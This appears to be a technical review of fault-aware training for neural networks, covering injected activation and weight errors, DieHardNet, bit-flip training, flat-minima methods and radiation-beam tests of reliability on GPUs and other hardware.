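Training on single-value errors did not improve reliability. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues report that it did not alter the network's weights, and Cavagnero and colleagues report much the same for single bit flips. This is probably because the network already masks most small faults. If a fault barely changes the output, it also barely changes the loss and its gradient, so the training step is nearly the same as without the fault. Block errors change the output often enough to affect the weights. Networks trained on blocks alone were as reliable as networks trained on single values, lines and blocks together, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used only blocks to save time.

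Training with random faults wastes much of the effort for the same reason, and choosing faults more carefully can help. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) uses gradients to estimate how strongly each weight, unit output and bit influences the result, and draws faults more often where the influence is greater. It found faults that cause a given drop in accuracy with less than a twelfth of the usual overhead. This saving is in the search for harmful faults, and does not by itself show that the trained network is any more reliable.

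Simulations of permanent GPU faults by Tung and colleagues support the choice of multi-value errors. They concluded that the resulting errors are structured rather than independent, and called for fault models that include their spatial pattern. The injected values match the simulations less well. About half the corrupted values in the simulations were zeros, whereas multiplying by a random number between 0 and 100 hardly ever gives a result near zero unless the original value was already small. It also keeps the sign of every value. The Dropout2D results suggest that this mismatch may not matter much, but nobody has tested that on DieHardNet.

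At the other extreme, injecting faults into every image kept training from converging, and 75% was the highest share that worked. Neither paper explains the failure. One plausible cause is that with 75% the loss is in effect

$$\tfrac{1}{4} L(w) + \tfrac{3}{4} L_{\text{fault}}(w)$$

and the clean quarter gives every step some reliable information about the task. Without it, a network that has not yet learned to recognise anything has to learn from damaged feature maps alone. Rusak and colleagues also kept half their images clean when they trained with image noise.

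### How much of the gain comes from training?

To measure regret, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected a fault into every test image, choosing at random among single-value, line and block errors.

| Design | Regret on CIFAR-10 | Regret on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet44 | 18.20 | 16.38 |
| ReLU6 | 10.60 | 13.55 |
| ReLU6 and fault-aware training | 9.35 | 11.76 |
| ReLU6 and reordered layers | 7.73 | 10.48 |
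| ReLU6, reordered layers and fault-aware training | 5.92 | 7.46 |

On CIFAR-10, the full design lowers regret by 12.28 points, of which ReLU6 alone accounts for 7.60. Fault-aware training lowers regret by another 1.25 points with the layers in their usual order (10.60 to 9.35) and by 1.81 with the layers reordered (7.73 to 5.92). The training therefore accounts for 10% to 15% of the total gain.

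Training accounts for a larger share of the gain on CIFAR-100, where the full design gains 8.92 points. It contributes 1.79 of those points in the usual order and 3.02 in the new one, or 20% to 34%. ReLU6 helps much less here, adding 2.83 points, so more errors are left for training to reduce.

These contributions are small enough for chance to matter. The published error bars come from five rounds of fault injection, so they reflect variation in which faults were injected but not variation between training runs. Still, training with faults helped in all four comparisons.

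The table also lacks a row for a network with ordinary ReLU and fault-aware training. Training alone might achieve some of the improvement credited to ReLU6. It might also fail altogether without ReLU6's limit, because the injected errors would pass through the network at full size. The experiment therefore measures only what training adds to a network that already uses ReLU6.

The test faults come from the same injector as the training faults, so the last row of the table measures protection against familiar kinds of fault, although training did not include the single-value and line errors.

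Cavagnero and colleagues also checked whether the training had changed the weights. On CIFAR-10, the average weight was −0.0041 in the standard network and −0.0023 in the hardened one, which they describe as a halving of magnitude. Positive and negative weights cancel in such an average, so it is a poor measure of their size. Their plot of all the weights is better evidence, and it shows the hardened network's weights clustered more closely around zero. One would expect this from the noise penalties of Bishop and of Murray and Edwards. But the hardened network also has ReLU6 and reordered layers, and either could have changed the weights.

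### How batch normalisation limits the training

Both teams blame batch normalisation for the small effect of training in the usual layer order. For example, suppose half the values in a feature map are 0 and half are 2. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 1, so batch normalisation turns them into −1 and 1. A ReLU that follows blocks the −1s and passes on the 1s.

Now suppose faults multiply a tenth of all the values by 20. The zeros stay at zero, but 5% of the values become 40. The mean rises to 2.9 and the standard deviation to 8.6. An undamaged 2 then becomes (2 − 2.9)/8.6, or −0.1, and an undamaged 0 becomes −0.3. ReLU sets both to zero because they are negative, so the difference between them disappears, even in images without faults. The network can learn a different shift $\beta$ to let some values through, but the next batch may have milder faults or none in this layer.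 The layer also averages the mean and standard deviation over all these batches and stores the results for later use, so the stored values do not describe clean images well.

When ReLU6 is placed before the normalisation, it reduces the 40s to 6s. The mean is then 1.2 and the standard deviation 1.5, so an undamaged 2 becomes 0.5 and an undamaged 0 becomes −0.8. The faults still distort the statistics, but the undamaged 2s and 0s stay well apart.

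The regret figures support part of this explanation. Training with faults contributes 0.56 points more on CIFAR-10 and 1.23 more on CIFAR-100 when ReLU6 comes first. But reordering also lowers regret by 2.87 and 3.07 points in networks trained without faults. Distorted training statistics cannot explain that, so the order must also matter when the network is in use. Perhaps the limit of 6 is tighter in the new order. After normalisation, most values lie within two or three standard deviations of the mean, far below 6, whereas a convolution's raw outputs may often come close to 6. A faulty value limited to 6 would then differ less from the values the next layer usually receives. Neither paper tests this.

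### Faults in machine instructions

For a more independent test, both teams used NVBitFI to corrupt individual GPU instructions.

Cavagnero and colleagues found almost no critical errors in the hardened network after single bit flips. When they replaced the results of a whole warp with random values, hardening reduced critical errors more than tenfold on CIFAR-10 but only 3.2-fold on CIFAR-100.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected a mixture of single-thread and whole-warp faults. On CIFAR-10, 10.65% of the faults caused critical silent data corruption in the standard network, compared with 0.10% in the full DieHardNet. On CIFAR-100, the share fell from 10.53% to 1.80%. The claim that DieHardNet is about a hundred times more reliable comes from the CIFAR-10 result. But each network received 2,000 injections, so 0.10% is only two critical errors. The true rate could plausibly be more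 than three times as high, which would make the reduction roughly thirtyfold. In a neutron beam, the standard network had 1.2 to 3.5 times as many critical errors as the full DieHardNet.

Faults reached the output about as often in DieHardNet, the hardened network, as in the standard network. On CIFAR-10, 44.10% of faults changed DieHardNet's scores, compared with 46.35% for the standard network. DieHardNet does better because the correct label more often keeps the highest score despite these changes.

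These tests cover only the standard network and the combined designs, so they do not show how much the training contributes. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues say they left out the simpler designs because these had not reduced regret, but that seems inconsistent with their finding that ReLU6 alone reduces it by 7.6 points. Training's share of the improvement could be larger or smaller here than in the regret figures.

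### What the training costs

DieHardNet's accuracy without faults is 91.31% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.23% for the standard network. On CIFAR-100, Cavagnero and colleagues report 69.48% for DieHardNet and 69.53% for the standard network. At one image a second, the 0.92-point loss on CIFAR-10 would add about 800 mistakes a day, whereas radiation would cause one error every few years. If the loss is real and not an accident of one training run, hardening a single ordinary processor this way would cause far more errors than it prevents. The balance is better in space or near a particle accelerator, where faults are much more frequent, or where engineers can avoid most of the loss, as on CIFAR-100. The published figures do not show whether the clipping, the layer order or the training causes the loss.

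Training with injected faults increased training time by 40% in the 2022 experiments, from about 50 minutes to 70. The 2025 paper reports an increase of up to 30%. The method adds no computation when the network is in use, because the injector is removed after training and only the weights remain.

Retraining can be a bigger obstacle than these figures suggest. *ESupNNet* (2026), which proposes a separate network to detect errors, objects that fault-aware training cannot harden a network that has already been trained and validated. It also cites the energy needed to train large networks. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge that DieHardNet has to be trained from scratch, and plan to look for a version that needs only brief further training of an existing network.

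### Several bit flips at once

More than one fault may occur in a network during a single calculation in a radioactive environment. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, simulated this on quantised networks. Before each run, their program picks a set number of bits from anywhere in the network, then flips each one when the calculation reaches it. They used handwritten digits to test a small network and CIFAR-10 to test MobileNetV2, a network for mobile devices. As the number of flips increased, the accuracy of both networks eventually fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

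They then trained the same networks with flips. For a 1% loss of accuracy, the fault-aware small network tolerates just over 1.5 times as many flips as the standard one, and the fault-aware MobileNetV2 tolerates three times as many as its standard version. Accuracy without faults stayed the same. Training always used the same number of flips as the test, so the results do not show what happens if an engineer guesses the number wrong.

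The experiment also leaves out the most harmful faults, which are bit flips in the biases and running sums. These values have 32 bits, while the inputs, weights and outputs have 8. Flips in the 32-bit values did the most harm on Jonckers and colleagues' simulated chip too, in much the same way. Injecting them made training unstable, so Vinck and colleagues stopped doing so and assumed that hardware protects the biases and running sums.

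The instability resembles the trouble with batch normalisation. To store a value $x$ in $b$ bits, the network divides it by a scale $s$, rounds it and clips it to the available range:

$$\hat x = s \cdot \text{clamp}\!\left(\text{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right),\, -2^{b-1},\, 2^{b-1}-1\right)$$

During training, the program keeps adjusting $s$ to fit the values that occur. With 8 bits and $s = 0.05$, the range runs from −6.4 to 6.35. If one very large error makes the program raise $s$ to 50, every value in the original range rounds to zero.

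Training tripled MobileNetV2's tolerance of the milder faults, but the worst ones still need hardware protection. The bit flips also hit the 8-bit weights, so the gain was not measured for faults in computed values alone.

### Transformers and language models

Most of this work concerns small image classifiers. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues expect their method to transfer easily to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but they didn't test this. *ReaLM* (2025), which proposes a checksum method for language models, includes a table that rates the scalability of fault-aware fine-tuning as low and the overhead of using it to recover from faults as prohibitive.

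In the largest test so far, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (*Fault-tolerant foundation models*, 2026) trained thousands of transformers, with 7.9 million to 930 million parameters, on text from the web. Their aim is to save energy by running chips at very low voltage. The energy a chip needs to switch a circuit rises with the square of its voltage, so these chips use much less power, but they make frequent errors.

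A matrix product consists of long sums of products. The simulated chip detects its own errors by checking the running total after every four products, using a test based on remainders that takes little computation. If the check fails, the chip discards those four products and continues from the previous total, so an error of any size leaves the sum missing four terms. Training imitates this by zeroing random blocks of four numbers in the matrices, with a probability $p$ of up to 20%, and choosing new blocks for each text sequence. This is in effect a form of dropout.

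Models trained without faults broke down when the same faults occurred in use. Under faults, more training data could make these models worse, although it normally improves a language model. Their predictions became less certain, as if all the scores had moved closer together. Rescaling the scores could repair only part of the damage, because the faults had also scrambled them relative to one another. Models trained with faults lost almost no performance until the fault rate in use exceeded the rate in training.

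To measure the price of this protection, McCourt and colleagues compare each fault-trained model with an ordinary one on reliable hardware. If $L(p, N, D)$ is the prediction error of a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ words or word fragments at fault rate $p$, they look for the size $\eta$ at which

$$L(0, \eta, D) = L(p, N, D)$$

For example, if a fault-trained model with 100 million parameters predicts as well as an ordinary one with 60 million, $\eta/N$ is 0.6, and the other 40% of its capacity goes on coping with faults. According to their fitted curves, this ratio first falls as models grow and then rises again beyond a certain size. The rise comes from an additional term in the formula for how the error depends on size:

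$$L_N = e^{\alpha_0 - \alpha_1 n - \alpha_2 n^2}, \qquad n = \ln\frac{N}{N_0}$$

where $N_0$ is a fixed reference size. Without faults, $\alpha_2$ is set to zero and the error falls at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale. With faults, $\alpha_2$ is positive, so the fall speeds up as the model grows. If the models protected themselves merely by keeping several copies of each value, the ratio should decline steadily with size. McCourt and colleagues take the rise as a sign that they learn something like an efficient error-correcting code, in which the redundancy stays a fixed share of the whole.

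That conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. Nobody has yet found such a code in the weights. The curves describe models with unlimited training data, but the six largest sizes trained on at most 20 words or word fragments per parameter. The fits also assume that faults do not raise the lowest error a model could ever reach. The experiments were too small to check this. If the assumption is wrong, the useful share could still fall to zero in very large models. The team says the upturn is also visible in the data without the fitted formula.

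Fault-trained models also need more text to learn as much, and the additional amount grows with the fault rate. All of them were trained from scratch, so the study doesn't address the objection in *ReaLM* about the resources needed to harden an existing model. The study simulated the faults and left them out of the normalisation, the activation functions, and the first and last layers. McCourt and colleagues estimate that extending the experiment to models with about 100 billion parameters would take around 100 million GPU-hours, compared with the 40,000 they used.

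## How can a network be trained to tolerate errors in its stored weights?

Flipping bits in a network's stored weights during training can teach the network to tolerate errors in them. In the most detailed experiments, however, limiting the size of the weights provides most of the protection, and the flips usually add 0.5 to 4 points of accuracy.

### Why errors in weights are different

A bit flip in a stored weight can affect every image the network processes until the weights are reloaded, whereas a flip in a feature map affects only the current image. Flips in the weights also accumulate. Ma and Bloom estimate that memory in low Earth orbit has about one flip per million bits per day. At that rate, about 0.06% of the bits in an unprotected network are wrong after 1.7 years, which was enough to raise the error of one of their networks by 5%.

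Engineers also knowingly introduce weight errors when they run memory below its lowest error-free voltage to save energy. At 83% of that voltage, each access uses about 69% as much energy. About 1% of the bits are wrong at this reduced voltage in the memory that Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues describe in *On Mitigating Random and Adversarial Bit Errors* (2020). Reloading the weights doesn't help, because the same weak cells fail again.

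Error-correcting codes that repair one flipped bit per word cannot correct all the errors at a bit error rate of 1%, because 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain two or more flipped bits.

### Random bit error training

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, developed their 2020 method further. They compare it to data augmentation. For each batch of images, the program does the following:

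1. Clip every weight to a range from $-w_{\max}$ to $w_{\max}$.
2. Quantise the weights to integers of $m$ bits.
3. Convert the integers back to weights, run the batch and compute the gradient of the clean loss.
4. Flip each bit of the integers with probability $p$, convert them back, run the same batch again and compute the gradient of the faulty loss.
5. Add the two gradients and use the sum to update the original full-precision weights, which contain no flips.

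If $Q$ stands for quantisation and $\varphi$ for the random flips, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{\tilde w}(x), y) + \ell(f_w(x), y)\big], \qquad \tilde w = Q^{-1}\big(\varphi(Q(w))\big)$$

Suppose each integer step represents 0.01, so a weight of 0.30 is stored as 30, or 00011110 in binary. In the usual signed format, flipping the first bit turns 30 into −98, so the faulty run uses a weight of −0.98. If the two gradients combined give an increase of 0.02, the program adds it to 0.30 rather than to −0.98. The next batch starts from 0.32 with a new set of flips, so the errors don't accumulate during training.

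The clean loss protects clean accuracy and keeps training stable, but running every batch twice roughly doubles the computation. Bit flips from the start of training can prevent the network from learning at all. On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues therefore introduce them only once the clean loss falls below 1.75. Giving all ten classes equal probability produces a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, so the network has to learn something about the images before the first flip.

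### What quantisation contributes

The largest error that one flip can cause is about half the range of values that the integers cover. With a single range for the whole network, one unusually large weight widens the range, and with it the possible error, for every other weight. Stutz and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in a network for CIFAR-10 that trained without any flips:

| How the 8-bit weights are stored | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with 0.05% of bits flipped | Accuracy with 0.5% of bits flipped |
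|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 95.4 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| A range for each layer, centred on zero | 95.6 | 94.5 | 75.2 |
| A range fitted to each layer's smallest and largest weights | 95.6 | 93.5 | 59.2 |
| The same, stored as unsigned integers | 95.6 | 93.0 | 83.0 |
| The same, rounded to the nearest integer | 95.7 | 94.9 | 88.7 |

Clean accuracy hardly differs between the rows, so testing only undamaged networks would give an engineer no reason to prefer one. Rounding matters even more with 4-bit weights. With 0.5% of its bits flipped, a 4-bit network with clipped weights scored 92.3% when the program rounded, but 9.6%, no better than guessing, when it cut off the fraction instead. Stutz and colleagues suggest that a network can adapt to crude rounding during training, but that bit flips during use magnify the approximation errors.

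### Why clipping the weights helps

Clipping limits the range further, but smaller weights alone don't make a network more tolerant of errors. Suppose a layer computes a score as the weighted sum of 100 inputs, all equal to 1, where ten weights are 1 and the other ninety are 0. The score is 10, and flipping the first bit of any one weight changes it by about 1, or 10%. Dividing every weight by ten reduces both the score and the error tenfold, so the error is still 10%.

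Clipping helps because it is combined with the usual training loss, which favors confident predictions and therefore large scores. If no weight may exceed 0.1, the layer can reach a score of 10 only by setting all hundred weights to 0.1. A flip then changes the score by about 0.1, or 1%. Clipping spreads the weight over many inputs, as the noise penalties do in the two-weight model.

To test this explanation, Stutz and colleagues trained the network for only 90% confidence. With weights clipped at 0.15 and 1% of bits flipped, this change lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 70.6%, as expected if the demand for large scores spreads the weights.

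Tighter weight limits protect better up to a point. With 1% of bits flipped, clipping weights at 0.05 raised accuracy from 68.0% to 92.8%, but it lowered clean accuracy (accuracy without flips) from 95.7% to 94.6%. At 0.025, the network could no longer reach high confidence, and clean accuracy dropped to 92.9%. Setting a separate limit for each layer works better, since the first and last layers usually need larger weights. One such network scored 93.5% with 1% of bits flipped and 95.3% without flips.

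These networks use group normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from the current image. With a limit of 0.1 and a 1% error rate, accuracy was 91.1% with group normalisation and 81.7% with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation may do worse because the statistics it stores from training no longer suit a layer whose weights have changed.

Even if 32-bit floating-point weights are clipped during training, a bit flip in the exponent can later push a weight far beyond the limit. *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) addresses this by applying a function such as tanh to each weight every time the network reads it. The function never exceeds 1, so a weight that a flip has raised to $10^{38}$ counts as 1. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-18 with this function for five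 epochs, without injecting faults. With one bit in 100,000 flipped, the fine-tuned network scored 67.3% on ImageNet, while the original scored 0.1%. At ten times that error rate, the fine-tuned network lost more than half its accuracy.

### What the flips add, and how much energy they save

Training with bit flips makes a modest difference once each layer's weights have their own limit. The networks in this table were trained on CIFAR-10, and those with flips were trained at a 1% error rate.

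| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, careful quantisation only | 95.7 | 88.7 | 68.0 | 31.4 |
| 8 bits, clipping | 95.0 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 91.9 |
| 8 bits, clipping and flips | 95.4 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| 4 bits, clipping | 95.4 | 93.9 | 92.7 | 91.3 |
| 4 bits, clipping and flips | 95.2 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 92.5 |

At a 1% error rate, clipping raises the 8-bit network's accuracy by 25 points, and training with bit flips adds another 0.7. About half of that extra gain comes from higher clean accuracy, so regret falls by only about 0.3 points. Training with flips helps more when the other protection is weaker. With one limit for the whole network and 1.5% of bits flipped, it adds 3.6 points at 8 bits and 6 points at 4 bits. Capping values also gave most of the protection in DieHardNet on CIFAR-10.

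Training with bit flips is less effective without weight clipping. It made the network's largest weights larger, and Stutz and colleagues report that the network's scores and confidence were slightly less robust to bit errors than those of a network trained with clipping alone.

Stutz and colleagues report energy savings of about 20% for 8-bit weights, with accuracy falling by less than 0.8 points, and about 30% for 4-bit weights, with accuracy falling by less than 2 points. The savings apply to memory access, which is only part of a chip's energy use. At a 1% error rate, which corresponds to the 30% saving, the 8-bit network also loses less than 2 points of its own clean accuracy. The larger saving therefore seems to depend more on how much accuracy loss is accepted than on the number of bits.

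Networks tolerate fewer weight errors on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes than CIFAR-10, a bit error rate of 0.001% lowered the accuracy of a network with standard quantisation by more than 7 points, and training with bit flips improved on clipping by less than it did on CIFAR-10.

Low-voltage memory also holds the feature maps for a short time, and making a network tolerate weight errors does little to help it tolerate errors in the feature maps. With 0.5% of feature-map bits flipped, a network with clipped weights was 78.4% accurate, and one that had also trained with weight flips was 80.2% accurate. Training with feature-map flips raised accuracy to 89.8%. A network trained with flips in its weights, inputs and feature maps together had a clean accuracy of only 90.8%, compared with 95.4% for one trained with weight flips alone.

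### Flips that an attacker chooses

Attackers can also flip bits. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. A few well-chosen flips can reduce a network's accuracy far more than thousands of random ones.

Stutz and colleagues use gradients to search for a small set of the most harmful bit flips. They move the weights in the direction that raises the loss, quantise them again, and keep the changes only in the weights that changed most, up to a fixed number. In each of these weights, they flip only the most significant bit that changed. They repeat these steps many times. Their CIFAR-10 network has 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits at 8 bits each, and 320 chosen flips were enough to reduce the accuracy of an unprotected version to that of random guessing.

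Training on random flips gave surprisingly good protection against this attack, as did clipping alone. One likely reason is that both methods leave fewer weights that strongly affect the network's output. Training on the flips the attack chooses did better, raising accuracy under attack to 73.8%. But this training is hard to run, because the loss under attack can be 10 to 100 times the clean loss, so the gradients must be capped, and the result depends heavily on the attack's settings.

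### Looking for flat minima

Another approach is to look for a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The Hessian matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, so it measures how sharply the loss curves. For small random changes $\delta$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w + \delta)\big] \approx L(w) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

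where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. A penalty on the trace therefore imitates training with weight noise, as long as the noise is small.

Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, add a penalty on the loss's curvature, measured by the trace of its Hessian matrix $H$. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they estimate its trace from random vectors $v$ with entries of 1 and −1, because the average of $v^\top H v$ equals the trace. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector (1, 1) gives 6 and (1, −1) gives 2, so the average is 4, which equals the trace, 3 + 1. Two rounds of backpropagation give $v^\top H v$ without computing $H$. To keep training stable, they apply the penalty only when the curvature exceeds its earlier level.

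They then flipped single bits in a small handwritten-digit network with 32-bit floating-point weights. In the ordinary network, 48.3% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip cut accuracy by more than a tenth. Their training lowered this share to 38.8% with almost the same clean accuracy. Across their experiments, the training left 20% to 50% fewer bits that could destroy nearly all accuracy when flipped alone, and attackers needed two to three times as many flips.

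That still leaves more than a third of the weights vulnerable. A flipped exponent bit can move a weight so far that the curvature around its original value does not predict the result.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also looks for flat minima. It trains the network on the worst nearby weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon)$$

The program approximates the worst change $\epsilon$ by taking one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient at the changed weights and applies it to the original weights, much as random bit error training does with weights with flipped bits.

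Results for SAM conflict. In Pranto and colleagues' test, SAM left 48.6% of the weights vulnerable, slightly more than ordinary training did. But *Memory Faults in Activation-sparse Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that sharpness-aware training raised accuracy under memory faults by up to 19.5% in 4-bit networks. After ordinary training, networks that produce many zeros in their feature maps to save computation were up to 11.1% less accurate under faults than other 4-bit networks.

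The number format probably explains much of the disagreement. Flipping a bit in a 4-bit weight keeps the weight within the layer's usual range, but flipping a bit in a floating-point weight can push it far outside. The tests also differ. One counts the weights that a single flip can make dangerous, and the other measures accuracy with many faults present.

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) also found that the size of the error matters. The study added random noise to the weights of image classifiers, similar to the errors in analogue chips. With weak noise, SAM did better than any training with random noise, but with strong noise it did poorly. Large steps took the weights to places where the gradient almost vanished, so the network had little to learn from. Increasing the step size gradually during training reduced the problem.

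### Repairing weights while the network runs

Ma and Bloom combine fault-aware training with a repair method. They work with small regression networks that have 8-bit weights and predict quantities such as house prices or the remaining life of a jet engine. During training, a penalty pushes each row of weights towards a smooth pattern, namely a sum of up to 32 fixed cosine waves. In use, the program repairs a row in three steps:

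1. Approximate the row with the cosine waves and look for entries that lie far from the approximation.
2. Approximate the row again without those entries.
3. Replace the suspect entries with values from the second approximation.

For example, suppose a row contains the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and a flip turns 0.5 into −0.78. The program can use the other four weights to restore the value to about 0.5 without keeping a spare copy. It applies the same repair to the computed values before each activation function. Faults cannot corrupt the waves permanently, because the program can recalculate them from a formula.

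Ma and Bloom measure excess error, which is how far a damaged network's error exceeds that of the best undamaged one, added up over damage levels from 0.05% to 30% of the weight bits. In networks with the same weights, switching the repair on reduced excess error by 23.4% on average. Part of that gain makes up for harm from the smoothness penalty, which by itself made the networks more vulnerable on all six tasks. The reduction was only 13.7% compared with networks that had fault-aware training but no smoothness penalty, and this is the relevant figure for an engineer choosing between the two complete methods.

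The repair roughly doubles the arithmetic needed to run the network. It raised the error of undamaged networks by a median of 0.3%, but by 11.8% on one task. When less than 1% of the bits were wrong, an ordinary error-correcting code reduced the median excess error by about half, compared with about a quarter for Ma and Bloom's method. Once damage was widespread, the code gave almost no protection. The comparison comes entirely from simulation.

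### How closely must training faults match real ones?

Engineers can train a network on the faults of the particular chip that will run it, so that the training faults match the real ones as closely as possible. *MATIC* (2017) does this for low-voltage memory. Engineers first record which cells fail and whether each reads as 0 or 1. The program then holds those bits at the recorded values throughout training, and the other weights adjust to compensate.

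A network can tolerate many faults if they are known exactly. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) replaces each weight with the nearest value that its faulty cells can still store. For instance, if the first bit of a three-bit weight is stuck at 0, the weight can only take values from 0 to 3, so a 5 becomes a 3. With this method and a matching penalty in training, a 4-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet tolerated faults in up to 20% of its bits.

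A network trained on one fixed pattern of bit errors tolerates only the faults it trained with. Stutz and colleagues trained a network with clipped weights on a fixed pattern that flipped 2.5% of the bits. Its accuracy was 92.6% with that pattern but 38.4% with random patterns at the same rate. Without clipping, a network trained this way lost accuracy even when a higher voltage removed some of its faults. Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 85.9% when only 1% of the bits were wrong, although all of those errors had been present in training. Presumably the other weights had adjusted to compensate for the missing faults, so their adjustments became errors. Training on a new random pattern for every batch avoids this dependence and also works at error rates below the training rate. Engineers then don't have to record faults and retrain for every chip and voltage.

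The severity of the training faults seems to matter more than their exact pattern. Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with seven levels of weight noise and tested each network at several levels:

| Noise in training | Accuracy without noise (%) | Accuracy with test noise 0.03 | Accuracy with test noise 0.05 | Accuracy with test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
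| 0.03 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 68.0 | 52.6 |
| 0.05 | 78.7 | 76.3 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| 0.07 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| 0.08 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |

Training with less noise than the test never beat training with the same amount, and slightly more noise was usually best. Jacobson and colleagues explain this with a bound on the loss on new images. For training noise $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ larger than the test noise, the loss under test noise is, with high probability, at most

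$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma_{\text{train}}^2)}\big[L(w + \epsilon)\big] + h\!\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the training images and $h$ is an increasing function. More training noise raises the first term but lowers the second, so the best compromise can lie above the test noise. In another experiment, the network with the most training noise fitted the noisy training images worst but did best on noisy new images. The gains over matched noise are small, however. The largest in the table is 2 points, and accuracy at that noise level varied by almost 3 points between random draws of the noise.

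Ma and Bloom deliberately trained their networks on different faults from those in the test, so that the networks could not memorize the test faults. During training, they set a block of 25% of each layer's weight columns to zero, or reversed the signs in a block of 15%, and in a separate pass they set a quarter of the inputs to zero. In the test, they flipped short runs of adjacent bits, and two thirds of these runs were single bits. They then repeated the training with the same kind of bit flips as in the test. At similar severity, training with bit flips left about 3% less excess error than training with blocks. It did better on three tasks and worse on the other three, so the average difference could be due to chance. Training with bit flips at about a sixth of that severity did 6% worse than training with the original blocks.

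All these networks also used the smoothness penalty and the repair, which may have hidden some of the difference. Sign reversals were the training fault most like a flip of the first bit, but removing them left the average result nearly unchanged.

These results seem to contradict Cavagnero and colleagues, who consider a realistic fault model essential. In their experiments, and in those of Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues for DieHardNet, single errors were too mild to change the network, while blocks of errors improved it. This supports matching the severity of real faults and the number of values they hit together, but the experiments did not test whether the corrupted values themselves need to be realistic.

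Crude substitutes for bit flips, such as setting weights to zero, are also easier to justify for 8-bit weights, because a flip cannot take a value outside the layer's range. In floating point, a flip can raise a weight to $10^{35}$, and setting the weight to zero is a poor substitute for that. Ma and Bloom did not test their blocks on such weights.

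## Do the gains from fault-aware training hold on real hardware?

The gains hold on real hardware, but they are much smaller than in the best simulations. In a neutron beam, DieHardNet made 16% to 72% fewer critical errors than a standard network, depending on the chip and its settings, compared with 99% fewer in the most favourable simulation. DieHardNet also uses clipping and reordered layers, so this test does not isolate the effect of training. The clearest comparison of training alone comes from a chip maker's proton test, where fault-aware training reduced the number of changed predictions by about 60%.

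### DieHardNet in a neutron beam

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested DieHardNet at ChipIR, a facility in Didcot, England, where the neutrons have energies similar to those at ground level. About 13 neutrons an hour cross each square centimetre at sea level, while ChipIR delivers between 100,000 and 2.5 million a second, or 28 million to 690 million times as many. The team used 50 hours of beam time, which is roughly 570,000 years of natural exposure if each hour counts as 100 million natural ones. The quoted range of neutron rates would allow anything from 160,000 to 4 million years.

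The beam was two centimetres wide, so it covered the whole processor but missed the separate memory chips on the board. The test includes faults in the GPU's circuits, registers and caches, but not in weights held in main memory. Leaving out main memory can affect the results. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) cites a test of another device whose outputs stayed wrong when its main memory was inside the beam.

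The team tested an older Pascal GPU and a newer Ampere GPU. Only the Ampere GPU has error-correcting codes for its registers and caches, so the team ran it with the codes off and on. Absolute failure rates are commercially sensitive, so the published rates are multiples of DieHardNet's rate of critical errors on the same GPU. On the Pascal GPU, the standard network's critical error rate was 3.53 times DieHardNet's. This table compares the beam results with the earlier simulation, in which NVBitFI corrupted the results of machine instructions. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

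| Test | Critical errors in the standard network for each one in DieHardNet | Share of silent corruptions that were critical, standard network | Same share, DieHardNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, CIFAR-10 | 107 | 23% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, CIFAR-100 | 5.9 | 19% | 3.4% |
| Beam, Pascal GPU | 3.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Beam, Ampere GPU, codes off | 1.19 | not given | not given |
| Beam, Ampere GPU, codes on | 2.7 | about 12% | 6.3% |

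Tolerable errors were about equally common in both networks on the Pascal GPU, at 50.88 for the standard network and 50.91 for DieHardNet. As in the simulation, hardening barely changed the number of wrong outputs, but fewer of them changed the decision.

The smallest gain, on the Ampere GPU with the codes off, may be due to chance. The paper plots 95% confidence intervals but does not give the number of errors behind each rate. If errors arrive independently, it would take roughly 250 critical errors per network to clearly distinguish a ratio of 1.19 from 1, but only a few dozen in total for a ratio of 3.5.

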